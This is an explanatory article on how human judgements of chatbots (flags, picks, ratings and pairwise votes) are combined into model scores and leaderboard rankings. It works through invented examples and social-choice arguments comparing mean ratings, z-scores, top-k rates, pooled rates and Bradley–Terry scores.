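# Turning Human Judgements of Chatbots into Model Scores

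## What annotators record and how it becomes a model score

A chatbot, or conversational system, is a program that answers people in ordinary language. To compare chatbots, evaluators often ask people to judge the responses, then combine the judgements into one number per model. A leaderboard ranks the models by that number. Annotators are the people who judge, whether they are paid workers, experts or members of the public voting on a website. A turn is one user message and the model response or responses to it, though Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, call this an exchange and use "turn" for one speaker's contribution.

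### Why people do the judging

Software can score responses far more cheaply than people can, but ranking chatbots by automatic scores can put the wrong one first. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 contest for small-talk chatbots in which this happened. The organisers first ranked 23 teams on three automatic measures, and the Hugging Face team came first on all three. Paid workers then chatted with the finalists and rated how much they had enjoyed it on a scale from 1 to 4. They rated Lost in Conversation above Hugging Face, by 3.11 to 2.68. One of the automatic measures, F1, depends on how many words a response shares with the reply a human gave. The organisers found that answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like" earned an F1 of 19.6, slightly above Hugging Face's 19.5.

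Many evaluators now use another language model as a judge, but they still need human scores to check its judgements. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent papers on long-form text generation that used human evaluation. Half of them also used language models as judges, and researchers increasingly used human scores to test how good those judges were. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) found correlations of only 0.23 to 0.40 between language-model judges and human scores for the content of a response.

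### What a typical study collects

Annotators either talk with the chatbots or read what the chatbots wrote. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022), each worker held six conversations of at least ten messages, five with genuine models and one with a model that the researchers had deliberately broken to catch inattentive workers. After each conversation, the worker rated it from 0 to 100 on seven statements, for example that it was fun. Subasic and colleagues instead had annotators read a conversation up to some point, the next line written by a professional scriptwriter, and a model's attempt at the same line. Five people judged each attempt for content, style and whether it was a reasonable thing to say, producing 153,578 sets of marks in total.

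Most studies are much smaller. Among the papers that Mei and colleagues read, the median number of annotators was three and the median sample was 170 items. A study of nine recommendation chatbots in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) falls in between, with 109 workers who made 20,962 marks at about eight seconds each.

Annotators make three kinds of marks. One is a flag, which marks a response as bad. In the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for university teams building social chatbots, annotators flagged incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate responses. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues calculated each bot's error rate by dividing its number of flagged responses by its total number of responses.

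A pick marks a response as preferred or acceptable. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) showed annotators two models' responses at every turn and made them choose one. The conversation continued from the chosen response.

A rating places a response or a whole conversation on a scale. Alexa Prize users, for instance, used one to five stars to rate how they felt about speaking with the same bot again.

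One study can collect several kinds of judgement. *The RLLChatbot* (2018) describes the 2017 predecessor of ConvAI2, which let users vote single responses up or down and then rate the whole conversation from 1 to 5. No format dominates the field. Mei and colleagues found yes-or-no judgements in 26% of papers, pairwise comparisons in 22%, agreement scales in 22% and other numeric scales in 21%. The choice of format limits what a later score can mean. A count of flags doesn't show how bad each response was, a pairwise comparison doesn't show whether either response was good, and a rating depends on how the annotator uses the scale.

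### The annotator-by-model table

Most of the rules for combining marks can start from the same table, with one row per annotator and one column per model. In the invented example below, three annotators flag bad responses from three models.

| Annotator $j$ | Responses judged per model, $n_j$ | Flags for model A | Flags for model B | Flags for model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
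| 2 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 40 | 8 | 4 | 10 |

Here $n_j$ is the number of responses per model that annotator $j$ judged, and $c_{jm}$ is the number of model $m$'s responses that annotator $j$ flagged. Annotator 2 judged ten responses from each model and flagged eight of model C's, so $n_2 = 10$ and $c_{2C} = 8$. The ratio $c_{jm}/n_j$ is the annotator's flag rate for the model, here 80%. If annotators pick responses instead of flagging them, $c_{jm}$ counts picks and the ratio is a selection rate. If they rate responses, each cell holds the annotator's mean rating for the model.

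Annotators 1 and 2 rank the models in the same order, but annotator 2 flags more of everything. Annotator 3 judged four times as many responses as either of them and rates B above A.

The table no longer shows which responses annotators flagged, whether two annotators flagged the same one, or whether the flags came from one conversation or many. Real tables also have empty cells. Ji and colleagues compared ten models but gave each worker only five of them per task, so about half of a typical row would be empty.

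### From a mark to a leaderboard

Up to four steps separate a single mark from a place on a leaderboard, and evaluators choose a rule at each of them.

Often several people label the same response, and evaluators have to settle on one value for it. Disagreement is normal. In the data of Subasic and colleagues, all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items. If two of five annotators flag a response as unsafe, averaging gives it 0.4. A majority vote, which keeps the label chosen by more than half of the annotators, gives it 0. A rule that treats a response as unsafe if anyone flags it gives it 1.

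Annotators' choices at each turn then have to be combined into a result for the whole conversation. Smith and colleagues tried two methods on the same choices, leaving out the opening turn. They either averaged over turns or used winner-takes-all, where the model that wins more turns wins the conversation. For a chatbot trained on dialogue against one without that training, the win rate rose from 82% under averaging to 93% under winner-takes-all, as one would expect when a model holds a steady lead. For a large model against a small one, it fell from 52% to 49%, which changed the nominal winner. Ties played no part in this, because annotators had to choose a model at every turn. A three-point shift between models this close shouldn't be given much weight, but it would still reverse their order on a leaderboard.

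*Soda-Eval* (2024) argues for using the lowest turn score instead of the average, since a conversation with one critical error is hardly a good one. The drawback is that most of the conversations in that study ended up with the same score, 2. It is also unclear whose overall ratings the combined score should match. In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021), the average of turn scores tracked the ratings of outside readers reasonably well, but not those of the people who had held the conversations. Smith and colleagues found that late turns affected annotators' final ratings more than early ones, whereas a plain average weights all turns equally.

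One annotator may judge many conversations, so researchers have to decide how much weight to give that person's judgements. Smith and colleagues limited each worker to one conversation per pair of models and question. Ji and colleagues normalised every rating using the worker's own average and spread. The Alexa Prize organisers calculated a separate average for users who had talked with the same bot at least twice, which was 2.8 stars, compared with 3.0 for all users.

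The last step is to combine the annotators' marks into one score per model. In the invented table, adding up the columns gives model A 13 flags in 60 responses and model B 11 in 60, so B is the better model. Averaging the three annotators' flag rates from the same marks gives A 23.3% and B 26.7%, which makes A the better model. The rankings differ because adding up gives annotator 3 two thirds of the weight, while averaging gives each annotator a third. Other weights are also possible.

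Readers of a published score often cannot tell which rules produced it. Only about 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read explained how disagreements between annotators were resolved. Among those that did, the most common method was majority vote (38%), followed by averaging (24%). *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found much the same in datasets of labelled text, where 46% of publications described the method unclearly or not at all. Both figures concern how several marks on one item are combined, not how results are merged across conversations or annotators.

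### Scores and rankings

An absolute score, such as 3.11 out of 4 or 5% of responses flagged, is supposed to mean something without reference to the other models. A ranking gives only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between them. In ConvAI2, first and second place were 0.43 points apart and third and fourth were 0.11 apart, but both gaps became a difference of one rank.

Rankings do hold up better than scores when the annotators change. After the contest, two of the ConvAI2 organisers rated a sample of the conversations again without knowing which model was which. The paid workers had given that sample 3.29 for Lost in Conversation and 2.80 for Hugging Face. One organiser gave 2.78 and 2.47, and the other gave 2.71 and 2.00. Lost in Conversation came first each time, but the scores and the gap between the models differed. Annotator strictness, the tendency to give lower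 ratings or more flags than others for the same responses, changes the level of the scores but not necessarily the order of the models. The day of collection can also affect the level. Smith and colleagues noticed that their ratings depended heavily on it, so they ran all four of their models at the same time.

Ratings can also miss preferences that annotators have. Venkatesh and colleagues asked users in five studies to rate three bots from 1 to 5, and users who gave several bots the same score still had a clear order of preference among them.

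Scores for whole models are steadier than the individual ratings they are based on, because random errors tend to cancel when evaluators average many ratings. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of averaging on 200 written conversations about films, all between humans. They estimated what share of the variation in ratings came from the conversations themselves rather than from the annotators or chance. For satisfaction, the share was 0.30 with one annotator and 0.69 with the averaged ratings of about five. For how human the recommender seemed, it was 0.12 and 0.41.

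They also report a second statistic, which was zero for 17 of their 18 questions. They attribute the zeros to annotators who differ in strictness but agree on the order. This explanation seems doubtful because both statistics count differences between annotators as noise, so differences in strictness should lower both similarly.

Ji and colleagues ran their whole study twice and found a correlation of 0.969 between the two sets of model scores. This is impressive, but a high correlation is easier to reach when some models are much worse than others, and models ranked next to each other can still swap places. When the researchers tested every pair of models for a significant difference, 16% of the conclusions changed between runs.

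### Error and taste

Whether any of these rules is good depends on why annotators disagree. Sometimes one of them is wrong. ConvAI2 also invited volunteers to chat with the bots, and one volunteer typed little except "Bye" repeatedly, then gave the bot 5 out of 5. The organisers had no systematic way to separate such conversations from sincere ones, so they discarded all the volunteers' ratings, which is also a rule for combining marks because it gives a whole group a weight of zero.

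In other cases annotators disagree because their preferences differ, and neither is mistaken. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two large collections in which several people had compared the same pairs of responses. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Neither length is objectively correct. Differences in length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements that the researchers examined, while mistakes in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. These percentages are rough,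 because the researchers assigned the causes themselves after reading the examples, and one disagreement could have several causes.

If annotators disagree because some of them make errors, a majority vote or an average over enough people should recover the right answer. If they disagree because their tastes differ, there is no right answer, and the choice of rule determines whose taste counts. Suppose 60% of annotators like long answers and 40% like short ones. With enough annotators on every turn, the wordier model wins every majority vote and gets a win rate of 100%, while averaging gives it 60%. A majority vote can discard the views of many people. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that the majority label for whether a text expressed disgust agreed very poorly with the labels of 27 out of 82 annotators. Collecting more ratings does not remove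 such differences. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites an earlier study of whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people will answer a question even when they have no stable view on it, and that they may read the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Asking the same person twice can expose an unstable view but not a different reading, because they may read the question the same way both times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same response in 68% of 75 cases, and in 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. Unstable answers do not always cancel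 out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority label changed for 18.6% of the prompts.

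## The arithmetic of averages, top-k rates, normalised ratings and weights

When annotators' tastes differ, the rule for combining their ratings can determine which model ranks first. In the following invented example, five annotators rate three models from 0 to 100.

| Annotators | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (each) | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| 3, 4 and 5 (each) | 50 | 60 | 55 |

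Annotators 1 and 2 like A far better than B. Annotators 3, 4 and 5 prefer B to A, but only by ten points.

### Four rules and four rankings

The simplest rule is the mean rating. If $x_{jm}$ is annotator $j$'s rating of model $m$ and there are $J$ annotators, then

$$\bar{x}_m = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} x_{jm}.$$

Model A's mean is $(2 \times 90 + 3 \times 50)/5 = 66$. C's is 57 and B's is 40.

A top-k selection rate depends only on the order in which each annotator places the models. Let $r_{jm}$ be model $m$'s rank with annotator $j$, where 1 is the best. Then

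$$T_k(m) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathbf{1}[r_{jm} \le k],$$

where each term is 1 if the annotator puts the model among the $k$ best and 0 otherwise. B is the favourite of three annotators, so its top-1 rate is 60%. A's is 40% and C's is 0%. Everyone puts C second, so its top-2 rate is 100%, while A and B stay at 40% and 60%. Real ratings often contain ties, and evaluators then need a further rule, such as splitting a place between the tied models.

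A normalised rating, or z-score, measures how far a model lies above or below the annotator's own average:

$$z_{jm} = \frac{x_{jm} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the mean of annotator $j$'s ratings and $\sigma_j$ is their standard deviation, which measures their spread. *TangoFlux* (2024), a paper on a text-to-audio system, used this formula because its annotators scored so differently. In the invented table, annotators 1 and 2 have a mean of 53.3 and a standard deviation of 33.0, so their z-scores are 1.11 for A, 0.20 for C and −1.31 for B. Annotators 3 to 5 have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 4.1, so their z-scores are −1.22 for A, 0 for C and 1.22 for B. A model's final score is the average of its z-scores from all five annotators.

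| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 66 | 40 | 57 | A, C, B |
| Top-1 rate | 40% | 60% | 0% | B, A, C |
| Top-2 rate | 40% | 60% | 100% | C, B, A |
| Mean z-score | −0.29 | +0.21 | +0.08 | B, C, A |

The same fifteen ratings produce four different orders, and each model comes first under at least one rule.

A wins on mean ratings because the size of each gap counts. Annotators 1 and 2 each rate A 80 points above B, a total of 160, while annotators 3 to 5 each rate B 10 points above A, a total of 30. In a top-1 rate, only first places count, so B beats A by three votes to two. C does well only if second place is worth something. With z-scores, the 10-point gaps become 2.45 standard deviations, slightly more than the 80-point gaps (2.42).

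### How much a second place is worth

Top-1 and top-2 rates are examples of rules that award points by position. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) gives the general formula. If $p_i(m)$ is the number of voters who put model $m$ in place $i$, and $c_i$ is the points for that place, the model's score is $\sum_i c_i\,p_i(m)$. With three models, top-1 uses the points (1, 0, 0) and top-2 uses (1, 1, 0). The Borda rule uses (2, 1, 0), so each place is worth one point less than the place above it.

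Suppose first place earns 1 point, second place $s$ points and last place nothing. In the invented table, A then scores 2, B scores 3 and C scores $5s$. C passes A when $s$ exceeds 0.4 and passes B when $s$ exceeds 0.6. The Borda rule corresponds to $s = 0.5$ and gives the order B, C, A. No value of $s$ puts A first, so A wins on mean ratings only because of the size of the gaps between ratings.

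The choice of rule also affects rankings on real leaderboards. Rofin and colleagues applied several rules to GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, treating each test as a voter and 30 systems as candidates. The same system came first under every rule, but the human baseline ranked up to 13 places higher than under plain averaging. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor with 22 systems, three of the rules put a different system first. Top-1 counts were of little use for ranking the systems, because most came first on no test and therefore tied at zero.

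Averages can mislead when tests have different scales. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) includes a constructed example with six tests, where lower scores are better. Averaging the scores puts the systems in the order A, B, C, while adding up their ranks gives C, B, A. The systems score between 10 and 15 on one test and all score below 3 on most of the others, so that one test dominates the average. The same can happen when one annotator uses the whole rating scale and the others use only a narrow part of it.

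Colombo and colleagues also simulated 20 tests and replaced some of them with tests that ranked the systems backwards. Averaging produced a badly wrong order once they had corrupted two to five tests, depending on how clearly the systems differed. A two-stage method based on ranks did so only once they had corrupted ten or eleven. The comparison somewhat favours ranks, because in most of these simulations the corrupted tests also had larger gaps between systems than the sound ones. For human ratings, the result suggests that a few careless people who give extreme scores can distort a mean more than a rank-based score.

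### Normalisation as a form of weighting

Normalising looks like a correction to the ratings, but it also changes how much each annotator counts. Averaging the z-scores gives

$$\bar{z}_m = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{x_{jm}}{\sigma_j} - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

The last term is the same for every model, so only the first affects the order. The first term is a weighted sum of the original ratings, with weights proportional to $1/\sigma_j$. In the invented table, annotators 3, 4 and 5 each have about eight times the weight of annotator 1 or 2. Together they have 92% of the weight, compared with 60% in the plain mean. B overtakes A when their share passes $8/9$, or about 89%, because at that share their 10-point preference for B balances the other two annotators' 80-point preference for A.

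Whether normalising improves the scores depends on why annotators 3 to 5 give ratings that are close together. If they avoid extreme numbers, a 10-point gap in their ratings may express as strong a preference as an 80-point gap in someone else's, and normalising corrects for that habit. If they hardly care which model they use, normalising turns a mild preference into a strong one. The ratings are identical in both cases, so evaluators need other evidence to tell which applies.

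With z-scores, one point on a 100-point scale can decide whether an annotator has full influence or none. Someone who rates three models 50, 50 and 51 gets z-scores of −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, and has as much influence as someone who used the whole scale. Someone who rates all three 50 has a standard deviation of zero, so the formula divides by zero. The natural fix is to give every model a score of zero, which leaves that annotator with no influence.

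The best argument for z-scores is that they give everyone equal influence. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophical paper about comparing the strength of different people's preferences and of different moral theories, tentatively concludes that equalising the variance (the square of the standard deviation), as z-scores do, achieves this best. The main alternative is to rescale each person's ratings so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1, but this ignores how the ratings are spread between those extremes. If one annotator rates every response close to either 0 or 100, and another uses 0 and 100 rarely and puts most responses near 50, both already span the full range. Rescaling therefore leaves their relative spread unchanged, and the first annotator decides most comparisons. Equalising the variance reduces that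 advantage.

The paper also considers the objection that a moral theory treating most decisions as unimportant should perhaps have little influence on them, since nobody can be unfair to a theory. This objection has less force for annotators, because they are people. Still, giving each person an equal say is a different aim from measuring how much each person would gain from a better chatbot.

A more practical weakness is that z-scores depend on which models are in the study. Suppose the evaluators add a model D to the invented table, all five annotators rate it 0, and the other ratings stay the same. For annotators 1 and 2, the standard deviation rises only from 33.0 to 36.7, but for annotators 3 to 5 it jumps from 4.1 to 24.1, so they lose most of their extra weight. The mean z-scores become 0.76 for A, 0.56 for C and 0.14 for B. This reverses the order of the original three models, although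 their mean ratings and their top-1 and top-2 rates don't change.

With only two models, anyone who has a preference gives z-scores of +1 and −1, however large the gap between their ratings, so normalising amounts to counting votes. The philosophical paper proves that any method which normalises afresh for each set of options can produce a cycle, favouring A over B, B over C and C over A. It recommends measuring each person's spread over a broad, fixed range of options instead. Evaluators could approximate this by having every annotator rate the same varied set of responses and calculating $\sigma_j$ from those ratings.

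Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp (2024) tried to combine the advantages of scores and ranks in *Encoder vs Decoder*, a benchmark of language models. On each dataset, the best model gets 1. Each model below it gets the value of the model above plus a penalty, which is the gap between their scores divided by the standard deviation of all the models' scores. Models that don't differ significantly get the same value. This preserves the size of gaps within a dataset, which ranks lose. But if all the gaps are significant, a model's penalties add up to its distance from the best model in standard deviations, so the final order is the same as the order by mean z-score. The method is therefore as sensitive as the mean z-score to which models take part.

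### Counting turns or counting people

The need to choose weights is easier to see with picks and flags, because some annotators judge far more responses than others. In a second invented example, three annotators compare models A and B and may pick one response, both or neither at each turn.

| Annotator | Turns judged | Picks for A | Picks for B | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
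| 1 | 100 | 70 | 40 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 30% | 80% |

The pooled rate divides all of a model's picks by all the turns:

$$P_m = \frac{\sum_j c_{jm}}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

Here $c_{jm}$ counts picks instead of flags. A's pooled rate is 75 out of 120, or 62.5%, and B's is 56 out of 120, or 46.7%. The annotator-averaged rate is the mean of the individual selection rates:

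$$Q_m = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{c_{jm}}{n_j}.$$

It gives A 40% and B 66.7%. A wins on one measure by 16 percentage points and loses on the other by 27.

Both are special cases of a weighted score,

$$S_m = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\,\frac{c_{jm}}{n_j},$$

in which the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. Pooling sets each weight to the annotator's share of the turns, which gives annotator 1 a weight of 0.83. Annotator averaging gives everyone $1/3$. To find the point between them at which the order changes, let annotator 1 have weight $w$ and let annotators 2 and 3 share the rest equally. Then

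$$S_A = 0.70w + 0.25(1-w), \qquad S_B = 0.40w + 0.80(1-w).$$

The scores are equal when $0.30w = 0.55(1-w)$, which gives $w = 11/17$, or about 0.65. A leads above that weight and B leads below it. In general, if annotator 1 favours A by $d$ and the others favour B by $D$ on average, the lead changes at $w = D/(d+D)$, so annotator 1 needs more weight to overrule the others when their preference is stronger.

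At the same selection rates, B would lead the pooled ranking if annotator 1 had stopped after 36 turns, but A would lead if annotator 1 had stopped after 37. Pooling marks therefore lets the winner depend on how long one person kept working. Weighting each annotator by the square root of their number of turns is a possible compromise. It gives annotator 1 a weight of 0.61 and leaves B narrowly ahead, by 55.5% to 52.6%.

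The pooled rate describes a typical turn in the collection, and the annotator-averaged rate describes a typical annotator. Pooling may be reasonable if a company wants to know how often its heaviest users will be satisfied. Annotator averaging is the better starting point for a claim about what people prefer, although three annotators would be far too few. Annotator averaging is also somewhat less precise, because a rate based on ten turns is noisy. If each turn is an independent draw, the standard error of A's score, a measure of its likely sampling error, is about 6.6 percentage points with annotator averaging and 4.1 with pooling.

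Rofin and colleagues use the same method for benchmarks that contain several tests of one skill. They give each test a weight of one divided by the number of tests in its group, so that every group counts equally. Survey researchers can instead weight annotators so that each group counts in proportion to its share of a population.

So far, each annotator has judged as many responses from A as from B. Without that balance, the pooled rates can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. Suppose a lenient annotator picks 9 of A's 10 responses and 80 of B's 100, while a strict one picks 30 of A's 100 and 2 of B's 10. Both select A at a higher rate than B, by 90% to 80% and by 30% to 20%. But the pooled rates are 35% for A and 75% for B, because the lenient annotator judged most of B's responses and the strict one judged most of A's. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every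 group reverses when the groups are merged. Annotator averaging avoids it here, giving 60% for A and 50% for B. It doesn't solve the problem if some annotators never see one of the models, as in the study by Ji and colleagues, where each worker judged only half of the models per task. A model that happens to get more lenient workers will then look better than it is, unless the evaluators also correct for strictness.

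### What the rules assume about people's scales

Each of these rules treats some quantity as equal across people. Economists and philosophers have worked out the consequences in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

| Rule | What counts equally for everyone | What can differ between annotators without affecting the order |
|---|---|---|
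| Mean rating | A gap of one point | Average level, if everyone rates every model |
| Mean z-score | A gap of one standard deviation | Average level and spread, if everyone rates every model |
| Top-k rate | A place among the $k$ best | Anything that leaves each person's order intact |
| Pooled rate | One pick | Extra picks that benefit all models equally |
| Annotator-averaged rate | One percentage point of a person's selection rate | The number of turns judged, and extra picks that benefit all models equally |

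Ranking models by mean rating doesn't require annotators to score at the same level, as long as every annotator rates every model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, object that one annotator may score between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. But the second annotator's higher level adds the same amount to each model's total, so it cannot change the order. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, state the exact condition. Adding up people's utilities (numbers for how good an outcome is for each person) requires that gains and losses be comparable between people, but not levels. Differences between annotators can affect the order when one annotator's ratings span 10 points and another's span 100, or when annotators rate different models.

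The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses an extension of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to describe a limit on rules that do not compare ratings between people. Suppose there are three or more options, and a rule can handle any set of ratings, always produces a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. If the rule also treats people's scales as incomparable, its order for two options must sometimes depend on how people rate the others. This holds even if the rule uses the gaps within each person's ratings, as z-scores do. The reversal caused by model D is an example. Mean ratings avoid this problem only by treating one person's point as equal to another's.

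Top-1 rates are vulnerable in the same way. In the first table, A has a top-1 rate of 40% and C has 0%. If the evaluators drop B, annotators 3 to 5 rank C first, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. Rofin and colleagues measured how often this happens by adding systems to the GLUE leaderboard one at a time, in random order. On average, new systems changed the order of the existing ones about five times with top-1 counts and eight times with the Borda rule, but they never did so with mean scores.

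Selection rates have a hidden scale too, because each annotator decides how good a response must be to earn a pick. Verbal grades have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if some voters are tougher graders than others, an A from one person isn't necessarily a stronger signal than a B from another. One way to limit the influence of extreme scores is to use the median, the middle value when all the ratings are in order. In the first table the medians are 60 for B, 55 for C and 50 for A. An annotator who already rates a model above its median can't raise the median by exaggerating, but can raise the mean. If annotators 3 to 5 rated B 100 and A 0, and kept C at 55, they would still rank the models in the same order, but B would win on mean ratings, with 64 to C's 57 and A's 36.

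### The case for and against averaging ratings

The best defence of averaging treats a chatbot as a gamble, because users don't know in advance whether the next response will be good. Suppose each person values a gamble by its expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose also that the group's ranking should follow the same principle, depend only on how good each option is for each person, treat everyone alike, and put A above B whenever everyone prefers A. Blackorby and colleagues show, in a version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, that the group must then rank options by the sum of everyone's utilities, which gives the same order as the average when the number of people is fixed.

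These conditions are fairly modest, and they lead to a definite rule. However, the theorem is about utilities, and a rating of 60 is only a mark someone made on a scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky examine what would have to be true for a rating to stand in for a utility.

Average ratings can reflect annotators' preferences between chatbots only if the annotators evaluate chatbots by expected utility, and some reasonable people don't. If a single offensive response would make a chatbot unusable for someone, a high average rating won't reflect that person's preference.

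The steps of the rating scale would also have to be equal. Many studies use Likert scales, such as one to five stars, where the difference between one and two stars may matter more to an annotator than the difference between four and five. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers that used Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one of them justified this. Normalising doesn't make the steps equal, because it stretches or shrinks them all by the same factor.

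Even when the steps between stars are equal, average ratings can mislead because rounding to whole stars hides differences. Suppose an annotator's true opinions lie between 0 and 5, and the annotator rounds them up to the next whole star. Model X's responses are all worth 1.1, so each earns two stars. Half of model Y's responses are worth 1.0 and earn one star, and the other half are worth 2.0 and earn two. X therefore gets a higher mean rating than Y (2.0 against 1.5), even though its true average is lower (1.1 against 1.5). Rounding can change the difference between two models' averages by at most one star, so it can't reverse a large lead, but many chatbots are close enough for it to change which one ranks higher.

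Finally, different people's utilities need a common unit. Boutilier proved in 2003 that, under a further technical condition, it is enough if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and on the value of each. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that studies of translation can come close to this by showing annotators a correct and an incorrect translation as the ends of the scale. They see no equivalent for casual conversation, where people disagree about what an ideal response would be. They accept averaging if annotators use a continuous scale with shared examples at both ends and no single response would make a system unusable, but few chatbot evaluations meet all of these conditions.

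To test whether this matters in practice, the researchers asked 90 crowdworkers to judge stories by a human writer and by four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Each person read five stories from each source. The researchers expected each model to beat the next smaller one, the human to beat the smallest model, and the human and the largest model to tie. Mean ratings on a five-point scale supported only two of the five expectations. The researchers also asked annotators for the percentage chance that one system was a better writer than another, and the averages of those answers supported all five.

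The result is weaker evidence against averaging than it looks. The mean ratings put the four models in the expected order, but two of the three gaps, of 0.32 and 0.24 points, were not statistically significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rule out a lack of precision because they calculate that their tests were almost certain to detect differences of the observed size, which is hard to reconcile with the tests not detecting them. The ratings of the human writer are stronger evidence against averaging, because annotators rated the human 0.39 points below the largest model but slightly favoured the human in direct comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that the direct question measures how likely a preference is, not how strong it is. Like a top-k rate, it can't distinguish a slight improvement from a large one.

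### When the rules must agree

If every annotator rates every model and they all put the models in the same order, mean ratings and mean z-scores preserve that order, no matter how strict each annotator is or how widely they spread their ratings. Weighted means also preserve it if the weights are positive. Top-k rates can't reverse a unanimous order, but they can produce ties. If everyone ranks A first, C second and B third, A's top-1 rate is 100%, while C and B tie at 0%.

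Some of the rules agree even when annotators order the models differently. If all annotators have the same standard deviation, mean ratings and mean z-scores always rank the models identically, because every annotator gets the same weight. Pooled and annotator-averaged rates are equal if everyone judges the same number of responses. If one model's top-k rate is at least as high as another's for every $k$, any rule that awards points by position, and never gives fewer points for a better place, will rank it at least as high. In the first table this condition holds for B and A but not for C, whose position depends on how many points second place earns.

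When the rules give different results, arithmetic alone is not enough to choose between them. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) notes that statistics and social choice theory offer many methods but no clear way to choose one in advance, and proposes formal procedures for choosing. One benefit is that evaluators would have to justify rejecting the other rules, under which a different model might have won.

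Similar results from several scoring rules are reassuring only if the rules could have produced different ones. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined judgements of business ventures from human experts and language models using Borda points, z-scores, total wins in pairwise comparisons, and Copeland scores, which count how many rivals each option beats overall. All four methods gave substantively similar results. But when each evaluator ranks every option without ties, an option's wins from that evaluator equal its Borda points, and every evaluator's scores have the same spread, so converting them to z-scores doesn't change the combined order. The first three methods must then produce the same order, and only the Copeland score provides a separate check.

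## Scores fitted to pairwise votes and what one ranking cannot show

Averages and selection rates work best when every annotator judges every model, which is impractical on a public leaderboard with dozens of models. Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, shows each visitor two anonymous models' answers to the visitor's own prompt. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons instead of ratings because it is hard to get so many people to follow one grading standard. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes on about 50 models, an average of fewer than three votes per user.

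The obvious score for such votes is a model's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, notes that averaging win rates ignores how strong the opponents were. A mediocre model compared mostly with bad ones can outscore a good model compared mostly with excellent ones. Chatbot Arena therefore ranks models by Bradley–Terry scores, which are estimates of each model's strength fitted to all the votes together.

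### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose each model $m$ has a fixed strength $\theta_m$. An annotator's impression of one of its responses is $\theta_m$ plus a random amount, since some responses turn out better than others. The annotator votes for the response that makes the better impression. If the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution. The probability that model $m$ beats model $k$ is then

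$$p_{mk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-\theta_k)}}.$$

Models of equal strength each win half the time, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The odds that model $m$ beats model $k$ are $e^{\theta_m-\theta_k}$, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 2 and B beats C with odds of 4 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, 23 years before Bradley and Terry. Replacing the Gumbel distribution with a normal one gives the closely related Thurstone–Mosteller model.

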